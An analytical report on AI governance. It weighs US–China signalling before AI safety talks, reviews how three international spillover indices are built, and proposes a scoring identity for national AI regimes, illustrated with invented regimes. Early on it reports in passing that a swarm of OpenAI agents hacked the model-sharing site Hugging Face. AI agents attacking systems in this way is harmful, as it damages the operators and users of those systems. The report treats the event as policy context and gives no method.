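Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its curbs on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug between the presidents amid this friction. Bessent said that the military understanding was unrelated to competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

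Export controls on chips are a costly signal because American companies lose sales, but they signal determination to stay ahead. A government racing for the lead in AI has at least as much reason to impose them as a careful one, so Beijing can't take them as evidence of restraint. They also make it easier to believe that American safety proposals are meant to preserve a lead.

The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* contrasts Trump's rejection of calls to slow frontier AI development with his administration's forceful but nominally voluntary review of new models. In a post on his social network, Truth Social, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and presented his own leadership and regulatory authority as enough protection against the risks. A Chinese official trying to predict American policy would probably learn more from the review, which takes up companies' time,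 than from the post.

China's signals were mixed too. In September it agreed to discuss AI risks but rejected the American accusations of distillation. If the accusations are true and Chinese officials knew, American negotiators have reason to doubt what Beijing tells them about its developers, while Chinese negotiators have reason to doubt Washington if the accusations are false.

### Did either country's rules change the other's?

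No AI safety rule in the United States or China is known to have changed the other country's rules in 2026. The best-supported explanation for the talks is Anthropic's release of its Mythos model to a limited group in April, a month before the Beijing summit. Lee writes that the release appears to have driven at least part of the momentum for discussing AI safety. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, then came to worry about their own networks. Anthropic sent a costly signal by giving up sales to limit the release, but no domestic law required it to do so.

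The White House accord can't have started China's work on export controls. American companies signed it 17 days before China proposed controls on AI hacking tools on October 16, but Chinese officials had reportedly discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models by July. The American order in June against foreign use of Anthropic's models fits the dates better. But Mythos had already given Beijing a reason to think about who should have access to such models, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both governments may have reacted to the same events.

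It is no easier to show that China's rules influenced American ones. China has reviewed public AI services before launch since 2023. The United States asked its developers for early access to new models in June 2026, almost three years after China's reviews began, and American models that can hack are a more obvious reason for the request than China's example.

The clearest proof would be a document that makes one country's safety rule depend on the other's, as the official fact sheet of November 2025 did for export controls. Failing that, a regulator's drafts or explanatory notes might cite the foreign rule as a reason for acting. When officials began work matters more than when they published the rule, because a rule that appears a week after a summit may have taken a year to write. The response should also match the signal. If Washington required developers to report AI cyberattacks within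 24 hours, and Beijing began work on the same duty with the same deadline after hearing about it through the channel, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

Japan and Britain are useful comparisons for China because they also saw what Mythos could do and heard about the July hack, but neither is competing with the United States for the lead. If they tighten their rules at the same time and in the same way as China, fear of the technology probably explains more of China's change than anything Washington signaled.

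## How existing indices measure a country's effects abroad

For more than twenty years, researchers have scored countries on how their aid, trade, pollution and financial secrecy affect foreigners, but not on AI. Three of the resulting indices have detailed public methods, so readers can see how a country's laws or purchases become a score.

### The Commitment to Development Index

The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington and London, has published the Commitment to Development Index since 2003. It ranks powerful countries by how much their policies help or hinder poorer ones. The 2025 edition covers 38 countries and eight policy areas: development finance (aid and cheap loans), investment, migration, trade, environment, health, security and technology.

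The index mainly measures effort, meaning what a government does relative to what it could do. Wickstead and Mitchell (2025) explain in *The Commitment to Development Index* that they prefer measures a government controls because they want to give policymakers something to act on. Switzerland can't import as much from poor countries as the United States does, but its trade barriers can be just as low. For the same reason, the index counts aid as a share of national income and refugees per head of population.

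Rich countries may still find it easier to be generous, so the Center also publishes an income-adjusted ranking. A line of best fit gives the expected score at each level of income, and a country's adjusted score is how far its actual score is above or below that line. In Wickstead and Mitchell's illustration, South Africa scores −0.22 on development finance, which is 0.65 above the −0.87 expected at its income. Switzerland scores 0.64, which is 0.84 below its expected 1.48. In the Center for Global Development's *Commitment to Development Index 2025* (2025), the adjustment moves Norway from 3rd to 28th, South Africa from 29th to 13th, and the United States from 28th to last.

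Several measures give more credit for helping poorer countries, on the assumption that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. A partner country's weight is the average income of low-income countries divided by its own. In 2017 that average was $1,866 a head, so Mozambique, at $1,250, had a weight of 1.49, and Kenya, at $4,100, had 0.46. The same benefit earned more than three times as much credit if it went to Mozambique. A strict willingness-to-pay calculation would instead give more credit for helping richer countries.

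Percentages, tonnes and treaties can't be added directly. Wickstead and Mitchell therefore convert each measure into the number of standard deviations by which a country is above or below the average. They weight the measures within each policy area by judgment, then give the eight areas equal weight. They concede that the areas are very unlikely to matter equally for development, but think equal weights keep the discussion focused on policies.

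Scores of this kind are relative. If every country halved its aid, their scores for the quantity of aid would stay the same. To find out whether the whole group was doing better or worse, the Center for Global Development (2025) had to compare the underlying data for one key indicator from each area with the previous edition. It found that 24 of the 38 countries had got worse on more indicators than they had improved on.

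Sweden ranked first in 2025 for the third time in a row, followed by Germany and Norway. Official data arrive a year or two late, so these ranks leave out most of the steep aid cuts that the United States, Britain, France and Germany have announced. Three outside economists reviewed the index between 2018 and 2020, and one of their main conclusions was that it had become too complicated. The Center cut the number of data points, but the index still uses 69 measures.

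### The International Spillover Index

The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which links universities and research centers, reports every year on the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Its International Spillover Index is the plain average of 13 indicators, according to the Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026). The indicators cover harm embodied in trade, financial effects such as aid and profit shifting, and support for peace and the UN. Each is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less harm abroad. For example, if 20 tonnes of imported emissions per person scored 0 and zero tonnes scored 100, a country with 5 tonnes would score 75.

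Much of the harm from trade happens several steps before the final sale. *Europe Sustainable Development Report 2026* (Lafortune and Fuller, 2026) gives the example of one country that grows cotton, another that makes it into clothes and a third that buys them. To trace the harm back to the buying country, researchers use input–output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry.

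Suppose shoppers in Germany spend $1,000 on clothes from factories in Bangladesh. The factories use 30 cents' worth of Indian cotton for each dollar of clothing, so they buy $300 worth. The farmers keep a tenth of their crop for seed, so they have to grow $333 worth. If each dollar's worth of cotton takes two cubic metres of scarce water, the German shoppers account for 667 cubic metres of water use in India. If the factories emit half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per dollar of clothing, the shoppers also account for 500 kilograms of emissions in Bangladesh.

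Real tables cover thousands of industries that buy from one another in circles, so researchers solve for all of them at once. Let x be the list of every industry's output, y the list of what final consumers buy, and A the table of inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output. Then x = Ax + y, which gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by the harm it causes per dollar gives the total harm behind the purchases in y. If y contains only German purchases, the part of the harm that falls outside Germany is Germany's spillover.

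The method has two main weaknesses. First, the tables use industry averages, so a German retailer that pays extra for water-saving cotton gets almost no credit. Second, like consumption-based carbon accounting, the method assigns all the blame to the buyers' country, even though India's government could regulate its own farmers.

Countries that do well at home tend to do badly on spillovers. *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) ranks Finland first on overall progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, with 87.4 points out of 100, followed by Sweden with 86.3 and Denmark with 85.7. European countries take 19 of the top 20 places. The report also finds that rich countries cause most of the harmful spillovers, which is partly why even the Nordic countries fall short on several environmental goals. Lafortune and Fuller report that the EU and the OECD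 countries have the lowest spillover scores of any region, and that more than 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions arise abroad.

Giving every indicator the same weight lets trade dominate the spillover score. The Sustainable Development Report listed ten trade indicators in 2025. If the 2026 edition kept all ten, a country that scored 90 on each of them and zero on every finance and peace indicator would still get an overall score of 69.

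The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audited the network's main index in 2019. The network warns readers that a difference of two or three places is not significant, although a difference of ten usually is. Even a gap of about that size may mean little where scores are close. In the 2026 ranking, only 0.8 points separate Estonia in 12th place from Japan in 20th. Scores also depend on the choice of indicators. Cyprus scores 75.3 in the 2026 global report and 62.1 in the European one, which uses a different set.

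### The Financial Secrecy Index

The Tax Justice Network, a British campaign group, ranks 141 countries and territories by how much they help foreigners hide money. This depends on both how secretive a country's laws are and how many foreigners use them, so a country with moderately secretive laws and customers all over the world can rank above one with very secretive laws but few customers. Its *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) compares this to gun sales, where lax laws create a potential risk of mass shootings and the number of guns sold under them determines the actual risk.

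The index therefore has two parts. The secrecy score, S, runs from 0 to 100 and averages 20 indicators, which rest on more than 100 questions about a country's laws, such as whether it registers the real owners of companies. The scale weight, W, is the country's share of the world's exports of financial services. The Tax Justice Network combines them as

value = S³ × W^(1/3)

In the 2018 edition, Switzerland ranked first and the United States second. Switzerland had a secrecy score of 76.45 and 4.5% of the world's business. Multiplying the cube of its score (about 446,800) by the cube root of its share (about 0.356) gave it a value of about 159,000. The United States was less secretive, at 59.83, but had 22.3% of the business, which gave it a value of about 130,000. If the Tax Justice Network had simply multiplied each country's secrecy score by its share, the American value would have been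 almost four times the Swiss one.

The Tax Justice Network chose the formula to emphasize harmful laws. A country that cuts its secrecy score by a tenth lowers its index value by 27%, while one that loses a tenth of its foreign business lowers it by only 3.5%. The network also argues that the most secretive places deserve extra blame because they draw others into a race to the bottom. The formula includes this guess about how laws spread without a separate estimate of the effect.

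Because of this choice, the values no longer measure amounts of secrecy. The Tax Justice Network divides each country's value by the total for all countries and calls the result its share of the world's financial secrecy. But if a country split into two equal halves with identical laws, their combined value would be 59% higher than before, although nobody was hiding any more money. A regulator who wanted to combine the laxity of a country's AI rules with the size of its AI industry would do better to multiply the two directly.

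Becker and Saisana (2018) tested the index for the Joint Research Centre in *The JRC Statistical Audit of the Financial Secrecy Index 2018*. They found that the ranking depended mostly on scale, even though the formula cubes the secrecy score and takes the cube root of scale. On a 0-to-1 measure of how strongly the final value depends on each part, scale got 0.64 and secrecy only 0.02, because countries differ far more in scale than in secrecy. A country with 1,000 times as much business as another gets ten times the value, while raising a secrecy score from 45 to 75 multiplies the value by only 4.6.

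Becker and Saisana also recalculated the ranking in 32 ways, using different measures of the scale of financial business and different methods of normalizing and averaging the indicators. In the middle 80% of these versions, the United States, officially 2nd, ranked between 3rd and 22nd, and Britain, officially 23rd, ranked between 55th and 106th. Becker and Saisana still considered the ranking reasonably robust, and some of the alternatives, such as using trade in goods to measure financial business, are hard to defend. But a British minister could fairly ask why Britain's official rank was outside the range for these versions.

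Better data can change a country's rank as much as better laws can. The Cayman Islands published figures on its financial exports in time for the 2022 edition, and they were much lower than the Tax Justice Network's estimates. Its scale weight dropped sharply, which helped move it from 1st place in 2020 to 14th in 2022. *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (BVI News, 2025) reports that it was 19th in 2025 with a secrecy score of 73, one place ahead of Britain, which scored 45. For the two to rank so closely, Britain must handle roughly 80 times as much foreign business as the Cayman Islands.

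Counting Britain and the Cayman Islands separately is debatable, because the British government has to approve Cayman laws. The Tax Justice Network considers several ways to score Britain together with its dependencies. One is to take the group's worst score on each indicator, which would hold Britain responsible for every loophole. Another is to average the scores weighted by scale, but Britain's more transparent domestic laws would then mask the loopholes in the combined score.

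The index doesn't measure how much money people hide or who loses by it. Experts also disagree about what to measure. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Updated Global Financial Regulation, Transparency, and Compliance Index (GFRTCI)* (2025) ranks Switzerland among the ten best countries at adopting and enforcing global financial standards. Both assessments can be right if those standards allow a lot of secrecy.

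### Have governments acted on the scores?

Governments pay attention to these indices. Wickstead and Mitchell report that officials in 14 governments, including those of Germany, Japan and the United States, have confirmed that they track the Commitment to Development Index. Some countries have cited the Sustainable Development Solutions Network's work in their progress reviews to the UN. The Tax Justice Network regularly sends its assessments to the governments it ranks and invites corrections.

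However, no government is known to have changed a policy because of its place in any of the three indices. Even when a country's score improves, its ranking is seldom the best explanation. For example, harmful fishing subsidies in the countries that the Center for Global Development ranks fell from an average of 7.9% of the industry's output in 2020 to 5.3% in 2022. But governments had been negotiating limits on such subsidies at the World Trade Organization for years, and adopted an agreement in mid-2022.

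Attention doesn't prevent decline either. Of the ten highest-ranked countries in the 2025 Commitment to Development Index, only Norway improved on more key indicators than it worsened. The governments of Australia, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden have helped fund the Center's European program, which supports the index, though the Center says its researchers alone decide on the methods. The Center publishes the full calculations, so skeptics can check them.

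The three indices aren't independent evidence about a country, because they share data. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, for example, uses the Tax Justice Network's Financial Secrecy Index as one of its indicators for rich countries. An error by the Tax Justice Network could therefore lower a country's standing in both indices.

### Design choices

Measuring outcomes can favor poor countries over rich ones regardless of their policies. Residents of a low-income country can afford few imports, so it gets a good spillover score even without any policy to protect foreigners. If it grew richer, its score would probably fall, even if its laws stayed the same. Measuring effort avoids this problem but can give countries credit for symbolic acts. The Commitment to Development Index, for instance, gives credit for joining treaties, whether or not the treaties change anything. An index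 that reported both outcomes and effort would let readers see which countries try hard and still do a lot of damage.

Per-person figures and totals can move in opposite directions. Emissions per person fell in 28 of the Center's 38 countries between 2019 and 2023, yet the group's total emissions rose by 3% because China's increase was larger than all the other countries' reductions combined. Per-person figures are fairer for comparing governments' efforts, but the damage to the climate depends on total emissions, and the damage from any other global harm would also depend on the total.

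Combining everything into one number can hide a country's effects abroad. The spillover indicators also count towards the network's main index, but they are only 13 of its 101 global indicators, so good results at home easily outweigh them. Becker and Saisana recommended that the Tax Justice Network plot secrecy against scale instead of combining them. They accepted that a single ranking attracts more attention, which matters to a campaign group. A government choosing between policies has less use for a ranking and needs to know whether secrecy or scale is causing the problem.

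Some effects that an index should not ignore are too hard to measure. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Center adjusted Russia's score in its 2023 index, an adjustment that Wickstead and Mitchell call "inevitably a little ad hoc". In 2025 it removed both Russia and Israel, because the index could not meaningfully quantify or compare the effects of their wars. Some of the damage from Russia's invasion still counts against other countries, though no longer against Russia, because governments lost points for subsidizing fuel when the war drove up prices.

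The Sustainable Development Solutions Network's spillover score counts exports of major weapons as harmful, so arming Ukraine lowers a country's score. The network kept this indicator but added a note that it is not a judgment on policies in that war. The score leaves out air and water pollution that crosses borders, because the source is hard to identify. If three tanneries moved upstream across a border and the river carried their waste back, the score would miss it.

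Missing data is easier to handle when a government could have reported it. The Center generally gives a country the worst score in the group if it fails to report figures to an international body it belongs to, and the Tax Justice Network has treated unanswered questions as complete secrecy. This removes the incentive to hide bad results. The United Arab Emirates had 12 gaps in the 2025 Commitment to Development Index and Saudi Arabia had 10, so the rule affects rankings. But the rule would make no sense for the effects of a war, which no government could report as a single figure. The Center could instead have scored Russia and Israel on the eight policy areas, left them unranked and marked the wars as unmeasured. Readers would then have seen the most serious omission next to the scores it affects.

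## Scoring AI regimes by their global effect

Indices of aid, trade and financial secrecy draw on tariffs, budgets and company registers that governments already publish, but few such records exist for AI. A global score for an AI regime therefore has to combine some decent measurements with several educated guesses, and it is useful only if readers can tell which are which.

The score follows the accounting identity G = H + D + S + M + R. All its terms are measured in expected harm, so an assessor can add them without choosing weights. This avoids a common objection to composite scores. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a dispute between aggregators, who want a single bottom line because it attracts attention, and non-aggregators, who would stop at a set of separate indicators because they think any weights are arbitrary. Assessors can still make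 arbitrary choices, however, when they estimate each term of the identity.

### Indicators for each term

| Term | What assessors could collect now | Quality as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| H, activity that stays | Safety tests of the country's models; inspections, orders and fines; legal texts | Fair for tests and enforcement, weak for texts |
| D, displacement | Locations of data centers, research staff and new laboratories | Fair for large moves, poor for small ones |
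| S, spread of rules | Binding foreign laws with matching duties; one model's safeguards compared across countries | Good for the existence of laws, fair for companies' conduct |
| M, open release | How far a new open-weight model exceeds earlier ones on dangerous tasks | Fair for ability, poor for harm |
| R, rivals' responses | Rivals' drafts and stated reasons, test scores and chip purchases | Poor |

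Safety tests measure how dangerous a country's models are on specific tasks, but not how much of their safety is due to the law. To estimate that, an assessor could compare companies that a law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. For example, if the American state laws work, safeguards should improve more at companies just above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold than at companies just below it. The comparison would be rough because there are so few frontier developers.

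Legal texts are easier to collect. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, developed a method that scores all of a government's AI policies, from statutes to voluntary guidance, and ties each score to the provision that supports it. They apply it to seven countries and the EU, and stress that it evaluates written policy, not enforcement or results.

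There is a wide gap between adopting AI rules and implementing them. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on subjects ranging from children's rights to cybersecurity. It found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active government frameworks, and for 45% of those in developing countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) deals more directly with catastrophic risk, and uses public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. About two-thirds have fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter have them for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling risky deployments. A country that has done no more than write standards has probably done little to reduce H.

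For D, researchers could use data on computing to detect a mass departure but could easily miss a smaller one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of AI supercomputing performance at around 75% in March 2025 and the Chinese share at around 15%. China's share appeared to double to about 40% between 2019 and early 2022, but the data were too incomplete to show whether the rise was real. If researchers can't be sure of a change that large, they will struggle to detect a 15% loss of a country's AI activity. A supercomputer's location also doesn't determine who owns or uses it.

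Foreign laws are the easiest part of S to observe, as long as assessors check what the laws require. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of 20 jurisdictions without frontier developers, including the EU, provision by provision. It also records where a rule was confirmed to be absent, so readers can distinguish a country that has no rule from one that nobody checked. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. An assessor who only counted AI laws would therefore greatly overestimate how far the EU's duties for frontier models have spread.

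Company documents can show whether developers follow foreign rules voluntarily. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies still used GDPR vocabulary, but only Mistral, a European company, explicitly mentioned the EU's AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a privacy policy is unlikely to mention safeguards added in training. Testing the same model's safeguards in Paris and São Paulo would provide stronger evidence.

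For M, assessors can measure what a new release adds to the models that attackers could already download, as the comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek's model did for hacking. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people will misuse the model, how well defenders will use it and how soon an equal model will appear. Reasonably good data exist only for the last of these.

R is the hardest term to estimate. Test scores and chip shipments help with some of the questions in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, such as how well the United States can deny China chips, but they measure a rival's position, not its reasons for acting. Before a law passes, an assessor could ask forecasters what the rival will do with and without it. Only one of those two predictions could be checked against events, but a record of many such forecasts would show which forecasters to trust.

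### Three invented regimes

The three regimes in this example, and all their numbers, are invented.

Regime A is strict. Its country hosts 25 units of AI activity, and the rules cut the expected harm from each unit from 1 to 0.6, so H is −10. The rules also drive 15% of the activity to a country where each unit causes 0.8 more harm than it would have under the rules. D is therefore 25 × 0.15 × 0.8, or +3. Some other countries copy the rules, and a rival speeds up a little.

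Regime B imposes only a few modest safety duties, and it protects developers of open-weight models from lawsuits, which leads them to publish dangerous models they would otherwise have held back.

Regime C has no frontier developers, but other countries copy its law.

| Regime | H | D | S | M | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1 | −8 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 | +1 |
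| C | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

A ranks first on risk produced at home, B second and C last. The order by global effect is A, C, B, and B's regime is slightly worse for the world than no regime. B's government can still report a safer industry, because the harm from published models arises wherever people run them. A's government can report a fall of 12.25 at home, more than the drop in H, because its count leaves out the activity that moved.

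Now suppose A's rival responds with a crash program, so that R is +10 instead of +1. A's score falls to +1, and A drops from first place to a tie with B for last, behind C, even though A's laws, laboratories and data centers haven't changed. R is the term with the worst indicators, and theory can't settle its value, because in models of technology races a rival's response can help, hurt or make no difference.

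Leaving out R would not make the ranking safer to use. The OECD warns that composite scores may lead to inappropriate policies if they ignore aspects of performance that are hard to measure. Without R, A would score −9 whatever its rival did, and A's government would have no reason to find out how the rival was likely to react.

### Ranges, signs and turning points

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, recommends a central estimate with a range around it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that A's H is within 3 units of its central estimate, D within 3, S within 2 and R within 9. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the margin for G is

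√(3² + 3² + 2² + 9²) ≈ 10

A's score is then between about −18 and +2. Knowing R exactly would cut the margin to less than 5, while knowing H, D and S exactly would cut it only to 9. An assessor of A with money for one more study should therefore study the rival.

Suppose the margins are 2 for B's H, 6 for B's M and 3 for C's S. B's score is then between about −5 and +7, and C's is between −6 and 0. All three ranges overlap, but on these assumptions A still has about a 78% chance of being better for the world than C, and an 89% chance of being better than B.

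Such percentages look more exact than they are. HM Treasury notes that probabilities are often subjective and that estimating them for different scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy". It also warns that ordinary ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes. Much of the expected harm from AI may come from such outcomes, so an assessor should describe the worst plausible case separately.

When even a range would be a guess, the assessor can report just the sign of each term. A would get a minus for H and S, a plus for D, a zero for M and a question mark for R. C would get one minus and four zeros, so the assessor could conclude that its law does some good, if the minus is right. Because A's signs are mixed, the assessor couldn't tell from them whether A does more good than harm.

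Turning points are more informative and need no probabilities. A falls behind C if R is above +6, and does net harm if R is above +9. Anyone who ranks C first on these figures must believe the rival's response would cancel more than 60% of what A's rules achieve at home. The break-even formula for displacement can also include the other terms. With S at −2 and R at +1, A falls behind C if more than 40% of its activity leaves, and does net harm if more than 55% does. Other industries have seldom moved on that scale, but a country with a single frontier developer could lose nearly all of its activity at once.

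### Excuses and gaming

B's ministers could excuse their weak rules by saying that rules like A's would provoke a response of +10. The assessor should ask them to say in advance which rival will respond, how and by when. To correct for overconfidence, HM Treasury requires officials to adjust their estimates using the average error in past forecasts. In the same way, if a government predicted that a testing law would shorten its lead by six months, and the lead shrank by only two, the assessor should divide its next such prediction by three.

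The assessor should also apply the same standard to lax rules. If a government counts the danger that strict rules will lead a rival to race ahead, it must also count the danger that lax rules will lead a rival to loosen its own safeguards.

Governments could manipulate the better-measured terms as well. A legislature can improve a score based on legal texts by passing laws that nobody enforces. A ministry can choose a pessimistic baseline. If B's government claimed that harm from its developers would have risen by 6 units without its rules, when independent experts expected no rise, it could report an H of −10 instead of −4. An outside body should set the baseline before a law takes effect and make the same assumptions for similar countries. It should also give no credit for a fall in reported incidents alone, because the easiest way for a government to lower that number is to stop collecting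 reports.

### Size, double counting and partisan assessors

Countries with large AI industries will have the largest scores, good or bad. If a country had ten times A's activity and rules a quarter as effective, its H would be −25. Although that score fairly measures the country's effect on the world, it is a poor measure of its lawmakers. An assessor could adjust for size, as Wickstead and Mitchell do for aid, by dividing G by the amount of activity a country hosts, but that would be impossible for C, which hosts none. Prabhakar and colleagues instead leave computing power and the size of the economy out of their policy score, and an assessor could publish a similar score next to G.

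The 3 units in C's S also appear in the H of the countries that copied its law, so adding national scores together would count them twice. According to Adams and colleagues, the EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained in one existing index since its first edition in 2024. That index scores countries individually, so this one law can improve the results of 27 member states. To estimate the world's total progress, an assessor should leave out S and any changes in foreign policy that R includes.

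No assessor is likely to satisfy both Washington and Beijing. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and contributors to its report include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Two of the three project leaders work at Beijing institutions and the third at Cambridge. The findings may well be right, and the writers say the report should not be read as a ranking, but an American official would want to check the evidence. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about a report from an American think tank.

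Teams from rival countries could score the same regime separately and publish their disagreements. Suppose both teams agree on A's H, D and S, but one puts R at −2 and the other at +8. A's score is −11 or −1, so one team ranks A ahead of C and the other ranks it behind. Readers would learn that the teams agree about A's laboratories and disagree only about its rival, a much narrower dispute than whether A's laws are good.

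### Effects too distant to estimate

An AI law passed now could affect which governments and companies hold power in fifty years, and nobody can estimate such effects. HM Treasury uses a ten-year horizon for regulations and recommends describing in words any effects that officials can't quantify. An AI score could use the same horizon, but it should include all the harm from any catastrophe that begins within the ten years, since a permanent loss of control would do most of its damage after that. It should also state when each effect starts. If foreign legislatures take six years to copy C's law, a ten-year score counts only four years of the resulting protection.

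Ignorance about the distant future is also a reason to prefer decisions that a government can reverse. A's legislature can repeal a testing law if it proves useless, but B's government can't recall a published model. For projects that are hard to reverse, the British guidance suggests valuing the flexibility to change course as new information arrives. B's M could be anywhere from −1 to +11. If developers waited a year and learned that it was −1, they could still publish, having lost a year of benefits, but they couldn't recall the model if they published first and then learned that it was +11.

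### Three formats for a score

An assessor could publish a single net score, separate scores for home and abroad, or a home score that counts only if the regime meets minimum duties to other countries. The three invented regimes look different in each format.

| Format | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | −8 | +1 | −3 |
| Home score and spillover score | −10 and +2 | −4 and +5 | 0 and −3 |
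| Home score with minimum duties | −10 if it meets them | No credit, because it fails the duty on open release | 0 |

A net score is easy to publicize, and it requires the assessor to decide whether a regime does more good than harm. But a government that receives a −8 can't tell from the score alone whether to address displacement, its rival or its own laboratories. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the British guidance now emphasizes that value for money is a balanced judgment that doesn't depend on a single headline figure.

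Separate scores keep the better evidence apart from the guesses. With the margins used above, A's home score is between −13 and −7, while its spillover score is between about −8 and +12. The format resembles the Cato Institute's compromise on carbon, which was to report domestic benefits alongside global ones. Viscusi recommended the same in a 2023 peer review of the draft federal guidance. But the AI home score covers risk produced in the country, including harm to foreigners, while Viscusi wanted to know what Americans gain. British departments, which normally count only effects on UK residents, would therefore have to estimate the residents' share of both AI scores. Separate scores also let a government quote whichever one it prefers, which for B would be the −4.

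The format with minimum duties needs the least evidence about the rest of the world. It might require a government to make developers test for dangers such as help with pathogens before they publish a model's weights, to apply the same safeguards to exported models, and to warn other governments about serious incidents. Outsiders could check most of this in laws and official records without estimating R. Even these modest duties would show differences between countries. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for sharing risk information and running exercises across borders.

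The penalty for breaking a duty has to outweigh any points a government can gain elsewhere. Adams and colleagues lower a country's final score if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI in ways that pose serious risks to rights or democracy, which they found in 35 countries. They acknowledge that a serious violator can still score relatively well. If B were penalized 2 points for failing the duty on open release, its home score would worsen from −4 to −2, which is still better than C's zero. Giving a regime no credit until it meets every duty would prevent this.

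However, under this format, C gets no credit for a law that made other countries safer, and A is not marked down if its rules provoke a rival. A government that cared only about its score would have no reason to write laws that others could easily adopt. An assessor could avoid this by publishing the home and spillover scores, with their ranges, alongside a list of any duties the regime fails to meet.
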